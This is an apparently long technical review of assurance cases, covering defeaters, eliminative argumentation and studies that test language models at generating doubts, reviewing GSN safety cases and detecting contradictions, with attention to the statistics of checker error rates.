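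CLARISSA's three-valued rules do not depend on the content of an unresolved doubt. Even the doubt "I think there's something missing here" leaves a claim unsupported, so a person has to judge whether the doubt is relevant.

A false subclaim also leaves the claim above it unsupported, but not necessarily false. Even if a battery is safe whenever its fuse works, one with a broken fuse may also be safe, because it might never short-circuit.

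Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "exact defeater" for a defeater whose text is the negation of the claim it points to, which is the closest a defeater comes to a contradiction. The software doesn't detect exact defeaters, so the user has to mark them by hand.

### Eliminative argumentation

In 1620, the philosopher Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein turned this idea into a method for assurance cases called eliminative argumentation. The author lists reasons to doubt a claim and tries to resolve each one. Confidence in the claim increases as the author resolves more of them.

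Diemert and colleagues apply the method to the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. There are two main doubts about this claim: there might not be enough moisture, or it might not be cold enough. A storm over the Pacific resolves the doubt about moisture, unless the wind changes or the storm fails to reach the city. Further evidence answers both of these objections, but each piece of evidence raises another doubt that nobody resolves. The argument's author marks these as residual doubts to show readers what uncertainty remains. Evidence about the temperature resolves the doubt about cold.

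The amount of confidence gained depends on the evidence. In another of their examples, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, because neither can prove that software is free of defects. A formal proof would raise the confidence further.

Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a way to calculate confidence. They define doubt as one minus confidence, and by default the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in its subclaims and side-claim:

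$$d(\text{claim}) = d(\text{side-claim}) + \sum_i d(\text{subclaim}_i)$$

If there is 1% doubt about each of the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and 2% about the side-claim, the doubt about the light adds up to 5%. If the step is deductive, this sum is an upper limit on the probability that the claim is false, whether or not the doubts are independent. The limit can be very loose. Twenty subclaims with 5% doubt each would give 100% doubt about the claim, even if all twenty doubts had the same cause. Bloomfield and colleagues use the numbers to decide where to focus effort, not whether to accept a case.

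The main weakness of eliminative argumentation is that somebody has to think of the doubts. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing them changes the question from whether the subclaims support the claim to whether the list of doubts is complete. People who assume a system is safe are unlikely to list many doubts about it, and Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod inquiry's finding that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

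Experienced engineers can identify doubts well, though. The Large Hadron Collider case uses eliminative argumentation, and 105 of its 506 nodes are defeaters. Three senior CERN experts reviewed them and confirmed all 102 that the team had classed as relevant. They also identified six relevant doubts that the team had not: two that it had dismissed, three that it had written as claims and one that was new. Viger and colleagues calculate a precision of 102/102, or 1, and a recall of 102/108, or 0.94. The recall would be lower if there were relevant doubts that neither group thought of.

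### Early experiments with language models

A language model can write a list of doubts in seconds and has no stake in the system being safe. The experiments so far are small, and those described in detail here used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

CoDefeater, an early tool from researchers at Iowa State University, prompts a language model for defeaters. Its developers tested it on two systems and found that it could produce both doubts engineers already knew about and feasible new ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, describe this as preliminary success.

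In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) first tested whether GPT-4 Turbo understood the notation. They asked it 22 questions, such as what types of defeaters exist, and two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40, which the researchers equate to a grade of A. But the questions asked for definitions and made-up samples, so a good score shows only that the model knew what a defeater is.

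A follow-up by Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, used nine fragments of real cases, eight from the collider and one from an air traffic control system. The researchers gave the model each fragment without its defeaters and compared the defeaters it generated with the 20 that engineers had written. They varied whether the prompt included a worked example and whether it included background about the system. Two assessors also rated each generated defeater from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

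| Prompt | Similarity of wording (0 to 1) | Similarity of meaning (−1 to 1) | Average rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 0.57 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 0.49 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The first row shows why similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading the output. Its defeaters were the closest to the engineers' in wording and nearly the closest in meaning, yet the assessors rated almost all of them unreasonable. A sentence that starts with "Unless" and repeats the names in the claim will resemble a real defeater regardless of its content.

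Adding one example made the biggest difference. Background improved the rating when there was no example but lowered it when there was one. With only nine fragments, this could easily be chance. The original cases might also have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, since both were public.

The largest set of generated defeaters comes from the University of Toronto and Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian engineering firm. The researchers asked GPT-4 for doubts about nine fragments drawn from the collider case and a 317-node case for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Some prompts supplied background information, some asked for generic doubts and others asked for challenges specific to the context. GPT-4 produced 171 defeaters, although the separate totals that Rohlinger and colleagues give, 75 for the car and 97 for the collider, add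 up to 172.

Each defeater had to state what the flaw is, where it is in the case and why it matters. Reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or didn't comply, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater about the car was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine learning system. It got 1 for "what", 0 for "where" because it did not identify a claim, and 2 for "why".

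Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts. About 5% were hallucinations beyond repair, such as completely irrelevant text. These scores measure how informative a defeater is, not whether it is true. For example, an objection to "total reliance" on the collider's beam loss monitors scored 2 for "what". Viger and colleagues describe those monitors as an extra layer of protection on top of a system with about 200 other connections. The objection may still be fair if the claim it targets concerns only the monitors.

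Eight practitioners then used the method while developing assurance cases, which is a better test of usefulness. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the method especially helpful as a check after a first pass. About 30% of the defeaters in the study came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners. This suggests that people and models find different defeaters, so relying on either alone would miss some.

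Viger argues that using a language model to write defeaters is relatively safe, because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each defeater on its own, but a long list may still create false confidence if engineers work through it and conclude that they have covered everything. False doubts also take time away from real ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a systematic way to rank defeaters so that engineers investigate the most significant first.

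### How far two experts agree

To measure how good a model's defeaters are, researchers need experts who can recognise a good one. Rohlinger and colleagues compared the scores of two reviewers on the Toronto defeaters using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of defeaters on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

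A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows the agreement expected by chance for the "why" scores in the cruise control case. For each score, this is the product of the two reviewers' totals divided by 75, the number of defeaters.

| Score | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Agreements expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
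| 1 | 19 | 24 | 6.08 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 36.67 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 42.76 |

The reviewers actually agreed on 42. That is 56% of the defeaters, which sounds moderate, but two people who handed out the same numbers of 1s and 2s at random would have done about as well:

$$\kappa = \frac{42 - 42.76}{75 - 42.76} \approx -0.024$$

The other kappas were higher, but none was high:

| Case | What | Where | Why |
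|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| Collider | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

In both cases the reviewers agreed most about "where", probably because it is fairly easy to see whether a defeater names a claim. Whether a reason is "generic" or "specific and reasonable" is more a matter of opinion. The two assessors in the GPT-4 Turbo study agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.54. Stronger models won't resolve the disagreement, because it comes from how people judge the doubts.

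Rohlinger and colleagues tried to use a trained classifier to make the scoring more consistent. They used the language model BERT to convert each defeater into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then trained standard classifiers to predict the "what" and "why" scores. Some versions also used the defeater's position in the case and its similarity to nearby claims. They trained the classifiers almost entirely on the 71 defeaters for which the reviewers agreed on both scores, plus some artificial examples, and tested them on 92 others, mostly ones on which the reviewers disagreed.

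The best overall model had an average F-score (F1) of 0.84 for a "general" match with both reviewers, but only 0.43 to 0.69 against one reviewer at a time. The published figures are consistent with a rule that counts a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer. Such a rule would make it very easy to score correctly on disputed defeaters, because if one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, both answers would count as correct.

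A program that gave every defeater a 2 would do almost as well as the best model. The simplest classifier in the study seems to have done this, since its precision, recall and F1 on all four tasks (the "what" and "why" scores for each case) match those of a constant answer of 2. Its general F1 scores were 0.71, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.86, which average 0.83. The best model's 0.84 is therefore not evidence that it can tell good defeaters from bad ones.

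Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the model improved agreement by roughly 40%. On the disputed "why" scores for the car, the two reviewers had a kappa of −0.50 with each other, while the model had −0.09 with one and 0.10 with the other. But the researchers chose these defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which pushes the reviewers' kappa below zero. Random answers would have a kappa of around zero with each reviewer, so they would also appear to improve agreement.

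Choosing training data would be a problem even for a much better classifier. Defeaters on which two experts agree are probably the clearest ones, so a classifier trained on them learns to recognize obviously good or bad doubts. It then has to score the unclear ones, for which there is no agreed answer to test it against. It would give the same text the same score every time, but that score could be wrong. The experts' disagreement may also be informative. One reviewer might know that the failure cannot happen on that machine, and a third expert could use that knowledge only if the reviewer wrote it down.

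### Defeater Cards

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) proposes a standard form for recording such reasons. Engineers often add or dismiss a defeater without explaining why, so an auditor can't tell whether they investigated the doubt or just wanted to close it. Gohar and colleagues also found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to investigate.

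They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The resulting card has a section for basic data, such as the version and whether the doubt is still open, and six further sections:

- **What:** the claim or evidence affected, the doubt itself and where it came from.
- **Why:** the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it and how serious it is.
- **Who:** the expertise of the people involved and any automated tools they used.
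- **When:** what triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage of the system's life.
- **Where:** the component and operating conditions concerned.
- **How:** the response, the evidence that it works, its limitations and the remaining risk.

In one example, the case for a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight includes the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards by combining radio, radar and camera data. The defeater is that the drone can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it when the sensors disagree. According to the "why" section, the case relies on multiple sensors as a safeguard, but poorly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors.

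The card also lets readers criticise the response. Its description lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes, but the proposed fix only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which leaves radar clutter unaddressed. This gap would be hard to notice if the case only listed the defeater as "mitigated". However, the form doesn't prevent clerical errors. The affected claim is C3.2 on the card but G1.2 in the accompanying text.

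Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, but they haven't yet tested whether other people find the cards useful or make better decisions with them. Filling in cards for 171 generated doubts would also take a lot of time. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer documents many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make the case look robust. A complete card shows that somebody thought about one doubt, so an auditor would still need another source, such as failure records, to find the doubts that have no card.

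### Doubts that are ordinary hazards

Graydon has objected that researchers now use "defeater" to mean a hazard or failure condition rather than a flaw in reasoning. Rohlinger and colleagues report this objection and take it to suggest that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Engineers already have methods for finding hazards, such as going through each component and asking how it could fail. A language model that lists plausible failures doesn't offer the same systematic coverage.

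The published examples support this. All 20 of the engineers' defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo study describe something going wrong in the system, such as a power failure, a damaged cable or a late signal. Two are labelled "undercutting", but one of these is just a failure of communications between subsystems. Two others are labelled "undermining", but they describe malfunctioning magnets and don't question any evidence. A model could therefore match the reference answers by listing ways a particle collider can fail, without following the argument.

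Gohar and colleagues say that defeaters differ from the results of fault tree analysis because defeaters target weaknesses in the argument, but a safety engineer would call the defeater in their paper's first example a hazard. In that example, a drone can fly safely in the current wind "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

The two categories overlap. A hazard missing from the hazard list rebuts the claim that the list is complete, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that some defeaters may reveal hazards nobody had considered. The collider case deliberately argues over possible failures, so it is natural for its defeaters to be failures. A sensible first step would be to compare each generated defeater with the hazard log. If the log already contains the hazard, the case may only need a link to the hazard's analysis. If it doesn't, safety engineers should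 assess the hazard like any other new one.

Doubts about the reasoning would remain after this comparison. In one of Viger's examples, the cruise control case never considers incorrect sensor inputs, which suggests that its test objectives are incomplete. Sensor faults are an ordinary hazard, but the objection is that the tests don't justify the claim they are meant to support. GPT-4's scores for "what", "where" and "why" don't separate objections like this from lists of possible failures, so they don't show how well GPT-4 could find flaws in an argument.

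## Language models as reviewers of whole assurance cases

A language model can read an entire assurance case and report anything that looks wrong, including contradictions. Unlike CLARISSA, it doesn't need a written rule for every conflict. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) gives an example from finance. One sentence says that a rise in freight rates would squeeze a company's operating margins, and the next says that those margins are insulated from freight costs. Neither sentence negates the other word for word, so a solver would need a rule connecting freight rates, freight costs and margins. A language model may already have learned the connection. The paper's dataset has 5,940 examples sorted into 11 types of inconsistency, several of which also occur in engineering documents, such as conflicting numbers, units, times and terms.

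### Comparing statements two at a time

Much of the research on contradiction in text concerns pairs of sentences. In a task called natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A program can check a whole document this way by testing every pair of statements. With $n$ statements, the number of pairs is:

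$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For the 506 nodes of the Large Hadron Collider case, this gives 127,765 pairs. If a model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, engineers would receive about 1,280 false alarms and need about 43 hours to read them at two minutes each. If the case also had five real contradictions and the model found them all, fewer than one report in 250 would be real. Reducing the false alarms to ten would require an error rate of about one in 13,000.

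Leaving out the 105 defeaters helps a little, but the other 401 nodes still make 80,200 pairs, which would produce about 800 false alarms.

*LegalWiz* (2025), a system for legal documents, reduces the work by checking pairs in stages. A fast filter selects sentence pairs, and a small inference model labels them. A large language model then examines only the pairs that the small model labels as contradictions or labels with low confidence. This saves money and probably removes many false alarms, but a contradiction that the earlier stages discard never reaches the large model.

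Three statements can conflict even when every pair of them is consistent. In the earlier valve and tank example, a checker that judged every pair correctly would still pass all three claims. Testing groups of three would take more than 21 million tests for the collider case, and a 1% error rate would produce over 214,000 false alarms.

### Contradictions in long documents

The alternative is to give a model the whole document at once. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to decide whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, to list the sentences responsible. Without the list, a reader can't verify the answer. A model could include all the right sentences by listing every sentence in the document, so Tan and colleagues also measure the list's precision.

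ContraDoc is a collection of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories. It has 449 documents with an inserted contradiction and 442 consistent ones, averaging 37.5 sentences each. The reference answer for each contradictory document is a single sentence, so a model can get full marks without identifying the other sentence in the conflict, which an engineer would need to know.

Tan and colleagues' own method deletes the sentences a model flags as contradictory and prompts it again, until it flags no more. The model then rechecks the full list. With two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, this was arguably the best method for finding contradictory sentences, though no method was clearly best at the yes-or-no question. Repeated searching would suit an assurance case, which may contain several contradictions. However, if a deleted claim also conflicts with a claim still in the text, later searches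 cannot find that conflict.

Newer models still make many mistakes on such documents. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined ContraDoc with ROSCOE, a set of step-by-step reasoning texts. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on contradictory and consistent texts) of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt asked for a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, so the model might do better if asked to work through the text. A much cheaper model, jev, which only chooses between fixed answers, missed 49% of the contradictions in ContraDoc and 81% of those in ROSCOE. Running gpt-6-sol on all 1,646 texts cost $4.48, so there is little reason to use a weaker model on a safety case to save money.

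The wording of the request also matters. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) a chain of rules: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X5. They stated that X0 is true but X2 is false, which contradicts the chain, and asked whether X5 is true. They counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Models tuned to follow instructions scored essentially zero, and models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable.

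These scores don't prove that the models missed the contradiction. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail X5 anyway. Still, a model that answers only "True" would not warn an engineer of the contradiction. Asking a model directly whether the claims in a case conflict is therefore safer than asking whether the top claim follows.

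*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on conflicts among three statements. One of its tasks is to find 15 faulty memos among 700, which contain 2,500 statements in total. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another schedules her class for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly those 15 memos. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol performed with different software for handling the text.

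| How the system handles the memos | Correct answers | Cost per collection |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads them all directly | 44% | $1.17 |
| The model puts the facts in a table, and a script checks them | 100% | $0.58 |
| The software splits the text among many model calls | 92% | $7.23 |
| The model often rereads the text or checks overlapping parts separately | 10% | $3.11 |
| The model searches for memos with similar meanings | 6% | $2.77 |

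Similarity search did badly because it often returned related memos but not the full chain of facts that reveals the conflict. The script could combine every relevant pair of facts and compare the result with the other claims. Two weaker models also improved with this approach, Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0% to 64% and GLM-5.3 from 0% to 58%.

This result supports the division of labour in tools such as Trusta and CLARISSA, where a language model translates the text and a program does the logic. But the memos state simple relationships that fit neatly into a table, such as who teaches a course and when, unlike a claim such as "the design keeps overheating under control". Every collection also has exactly 15 faulty memos, so the test doesn't show how many conflicts a model would report in a consistent collection.

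A model that reviews one claim at a time may also contradict itself, for example by accepting both G2 and G5 in the battery case. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces 390 problems that each contain several related questions. Checking a model's answers together with a solver and repairing the conflicts raised a measure of consistency across each set from 0.56 to 0.94, without making individual answers less accurate. Consistent answers can all be wrong, but a solver could at least show a reviewer which verdicts contradict each other.

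Models do somewhat better on a related task, checking a claim against a supplied document. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports accuracies above 90% overall, both where claims and documents conflict and where they don't. The errors include 11 cases in which the document was inconsistent within itself, 6 mistakes in inference and 5 confusions about which person or thing a sentence referred to. On a similar task, Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the responses that contradicted or went beyond their sources, but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. At that rate, a case with 200 sound links between claims and evidence would produce about 58 false alarms.

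### An experiment with 960 reviews

None of these tests used an assurance case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Gerhard Yu and colleagues asked models to review four published GSN cases. These included cases for the part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system that predicts the paths of other road users, a pain-relief pump and the security of a messaging server. A fifth case served as a worked example. The largest of the five has 76 elements, which make only 2,850 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how models perform on a case the size of the collider's.

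Yu and colleagues first converted each diagram into indented text. They then turned the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's four review steps into four criteria. Each prompt explained GSN, described one criterion and asked the model to score the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). There were three versions:

- The plain version contained only this information.
- The stepwise version added instructions for finding each issue, describing it and suggesting a repair. The model had to report its findings in a fixed notation, such as `Issue(G3, ...)` followed by `Description(...)` and `Suggest(...)`. For well-formedness, it also had to list all the labels, mark the repeated ones and report them.
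- The example version added the fifth case together with a person's review of it.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed every case five times for each combination of criterion and prompt, for a total of 960 reviews (4 cases × 4 criteria × 4 models × 3 prompts × 5 runs).

The prompts changed the meaning of some criteria. In the Working Group's guidance, for example, a reviewer checks for dependency because two pieces of evidence may share a hidden weakness. The prompt tells the model to check whether each element is truly independent, so that changes to some elements would not affect others. But a goal is supposed to depend on the evidence beneath it, so a model that took this literally would object to every sound argument. None of the four criteria specifically requires comparing claims in distant branches. Yu and colleagues list "inconsistency identification" among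 the abilities of all four models, but they don't count the inconsistencies the models found or missed.

The models gave the cases middling average scores, between 2.5 and 3.75. DeepSeek-R1 usually scored them most harshly. Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual cases, so Yu and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

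| Criterion | Plain prompt | Stepwise prompt | Prompt with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Well-formedness | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Expressive sufficiency | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Agreement between the models was close to zero throughout. Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5, so the models may have been closer than the table suggests. Even so, an engineer could not learn much from one model's score, because another model's score for the same case would be nearly unrelated.

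A person then rated each review on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for informativeness, usefulness and coherence (here meaning that the review has no invented content). The table gives the average across the three measures.

| Model | Plain prompt | Stepwise prompt | Prompt with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
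| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The stepwise instructions made a clear difference. Adding an example raised the average across the four models only from 2.28 to 2.29, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt with the example was best.

Scores also differed between the three measures, which the averages don't show. With the example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.24 for informativeness, 1.93 for coherence and 2.68 for usefulness. Its reviews were detailed and mostly accurate, but only moderately helpful. One reason is that the models often criticised a case for vague references to outside documents. Yu and colleagues had not given the models those documents, and a developer who had them would gain nothing from the complaint.

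The ratings have a weak basis. Two of the researchers rated a sample and agreed on guidelines, but only one of them rated all 960 reviews. Experts often disagree about generated defeaters, so a second full set of ratings might have looked quite different. Yu and colleagues did not calculate precision or recall because they had no reference list of the true defects in each case. But they knew that the pump and messaging cases contained repeated labels, so they could have counted how many of these each review found.

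### Invented and missed defects

All four models sometimes invented things, whatever the prompt. Some reviews referred to GSN elements that did not exist, and others misdescribed real ones. For example, the pump case has two goals labelled G3, one about overdosing the patient and the other about underdosing. The overdosing goal has no support, as DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked support, although the underdosing goal has evidence beneath it.

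A program could catch some of these inventions by looking up every label a review mentions and rejecting complaints about goals that don't exist. It would not reject Gemini's complaint about G3, because a G3 without support does exist. Once an engineer had given the two goals different labels, the program could also check whether each has evidence.

The models also missed obvious defects. They consistently found at least half of the repeated labels but often missed some, even though the prompt told them to list every label and mark the repeats. GPT-4.1 did find all five repeated labels (G3 to G7) in one review of the pump case. An exact check of the diagram always finds every repeated label. The models also overlooked some unfinished goals, and the stepwise prompt made some models worse at noticing labels that break GSN's naming conventions. It therefore makes sense to run the exact checks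 first and use the language model for defects that depend on meaning.

A language model can invent reassuring details as well as alarming ones. In an illustration from Viger, an engineer asks whether a vehicle's automatic braking is safe at night. The model replies that it is, because of the infrared sensors, but the vehicle has none. Unlike a false alarm, such an answer gives the engineer no reason to investigate.

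Asking more models does not reliably solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a campaign that used groups of AI agents to find software flaws. In one case, more than 80 agents endorsed a security flaw that did not exist, and a single test disproved it. In another, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw, and a person had to overrule them. Agents with similar training can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Many claims in an assurance case also cannot be checked with a test like the one that disproved the false flaw.

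### Newer tools

The four models in Yu and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

Three other recent projects use language models or machine learning mainly for tasks other than checking for contradictions. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents an online editor that drafts GSN cases and detects which templates a case follows. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses AI models to predict missing links and to distinguish cases written by people from those written by language models. Viger's team is testing whether a language model can list the nodes that a change to the system would affect, which has worked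 in highly constrained scenarios, such as replacing one template with another. Such a list could show an engineer where to look for a contradiction.

The closest successor is *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* by Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026). Their system searches a company's documents and writes CAE cases to help show that a product complies with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. They tried it on a device that monitors rural areas for wildfires. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the resulting cases, 49 cited no document, which gives the company a list of gaps to investigate.

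A separate classifier then judges whether each piece of evidence supports its claim, treating the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. An earlier paper on the method, *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025), describes the reverse, with the higher node as the premise. The newer direction suits a review better because a reviewer needs to check whether the evidence establishes the claim.

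The classifier labeled 21 of 24 pairs (88%) correctly when tested on an independent auditor's records. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. All the pairs came from three requirements for one product. The classifier has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", so it can flag a claim as unsupported but can't distinguish evidence that contradicts the claim from evidence that is irrelevant.

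Ikhwantri and colleagues asked the product's owner, who co-wrote the paper, to examine a sample of predictions. The owner judged only 42% of this classifier's predictions to be technically correct, and a language model given the same questions accepted 25%. For a version of the classifier that used longer chains of reasoning, the owner accepted 50% and the language model 11%. The owner could also answer "unsure", so the rest were not necessarily wrong. Still, the gap between 88% and 42% suggests that the classifier's score depends heavily on who decides which answers are right.

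## How to measure a checker and what a clean report is worth

To measure a checker, researchers need cases whose defects they already know. They can then count the defects it misses and the false ones it reports. The miss rate is the share of defective cases that the checker passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Researchers need both rates because a checker could bring either one to zero by flagging every case or flagging none.

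A checker's error rates per case and per claim can differ greatly. If it wrongly flags 1% of the links between claims and evidence, and its errors are independent, a sound case with 200 links has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

A catch rate also needs a baseline. A checker that finds 70% of contradictions is useful if an unaided reviewer finds 30%, but much less useful if a reviewer with a one-page checklist finds 75%.

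### The clean-report calculation

Suppose that 30% of cases contain a serious contradiction, and that a checker catches 70% of those cases and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. These figures are only illustrative. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| No contradiction | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

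Of the 650 cases with a clean report, 90 contradict themselves, which is about 14%. In general, if $\pi$ is the probability of a contradiction before the check, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then:

$$P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.14$$

The clean report therefore roughly halves the risk, but about one in seven cases with a clean report still has a serious contradiction. The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 20% and varies the other two numbers.

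| Probability before the check | After a clean report, if the checker catches 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 48% | 36% | 9% |

The same clean report means very different things for a careful developer and a careless one. A checker can also work very well for its intended purpose and provide no reassurance about contradictions. The five structural checks on the battery case never flag a contradiction, so $m$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, and the probability stays at 30%.

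False alarms do less harm than misses if engineers investigate them properly, because they mainly take up the engineers' time. If engineers in the example correctly dismissed all 140 false alarms, 790 cases would be treated as clean, and 90 of those (11%) would contain a contradiction.

### The NASA survey

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that language models are fit for this kind of work. The two NASA researchers found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed generating defeaters and four proposed translating parts of arguments into formal language, with some overlap. Better results were a motive in 12 of the 14, but only eight described a study of efficacy. Those studies took three forms, and some works used more than one:

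- Knowledge quizzes, in four works, asked a model about the notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as what elements a goal structure contains, and 6 that required a small sample.
- Replication checks, in six works, tested whether a model could reproduce argument fragments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the human ones.
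- Comparisons between models or prompts usually scored each output by its similarity to something a person had written.

Graydon and Lehman object that the quiz answers are in online manuals. A model could recite them without being able to judge an argument. The replication checks have a similar problem. Their examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen.

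The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what aviation standards require of a real safety argument. The right answer is also unclear. Some studies faulted a model for not producing the right number of defeaters, but Graydon and Lehman ask what that number is. Comparing models doesn't help, since the best of five may still be worse than a person.

They suggest testing checklists as a cheap alternative. If a model has learned common patterns of defeaters from its training data, somebody could write those patterns down and give them to human reviewers. They also point out that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models. They conclude that the studies have not shown that the tools work, that the tools remain "experimental", and that there are good reasons to think they might reduce safety or fail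 to lower costs.

This is a fair conclusion about the evidence available in May 2025, but it doesn't show that the tools fail. Models have improved greatly since then, which may well change the results of a good study, but better models don't fix flaws in how a study was done.

### Which objections later studies answer

The 960-review experiment in *LLMs as Judges* avoids the weakness of the quizzes by having models review actual cases. It only partly avoids the training-data problem, because three of its five cases come from papers published in 2017 or 2019, years before the models' training data ended. But having seen a case probably helps a model less with reviewing it than with reproducing it, since a published case doesn't usually come with a list of its defects.

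The other objections still apply to that experiment. Its cases are small, and it compares models and prompts with each other, not with a human reviewer of the same cases. It also has no reference list of defects, an absence the researchers attribute to proprietary and security concerns.

The wildfire monitor study comes closer to real assurance work, but its test was very small and the right answers remained in dispute. Rohlinger and colleagues measured low agreement between experts, which reinforces the objection about right answers. None of these studies compares a checker with a checklist.

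### Seeded defects in other documents

Researchers who lack a list of real defects can insert defects themselves and test whether a checker finds them. Nobody appears to have published such a test on assurance cases in 2025 or 2026, but several groups have tried it on similar material.

The closest study is *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* by Bąba and Chudziak (2026). They took 112 short texts whose arguments people had already drawn as graphs, and made 404 copies with one structural defect inserted in each. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed every copy and every original three times.

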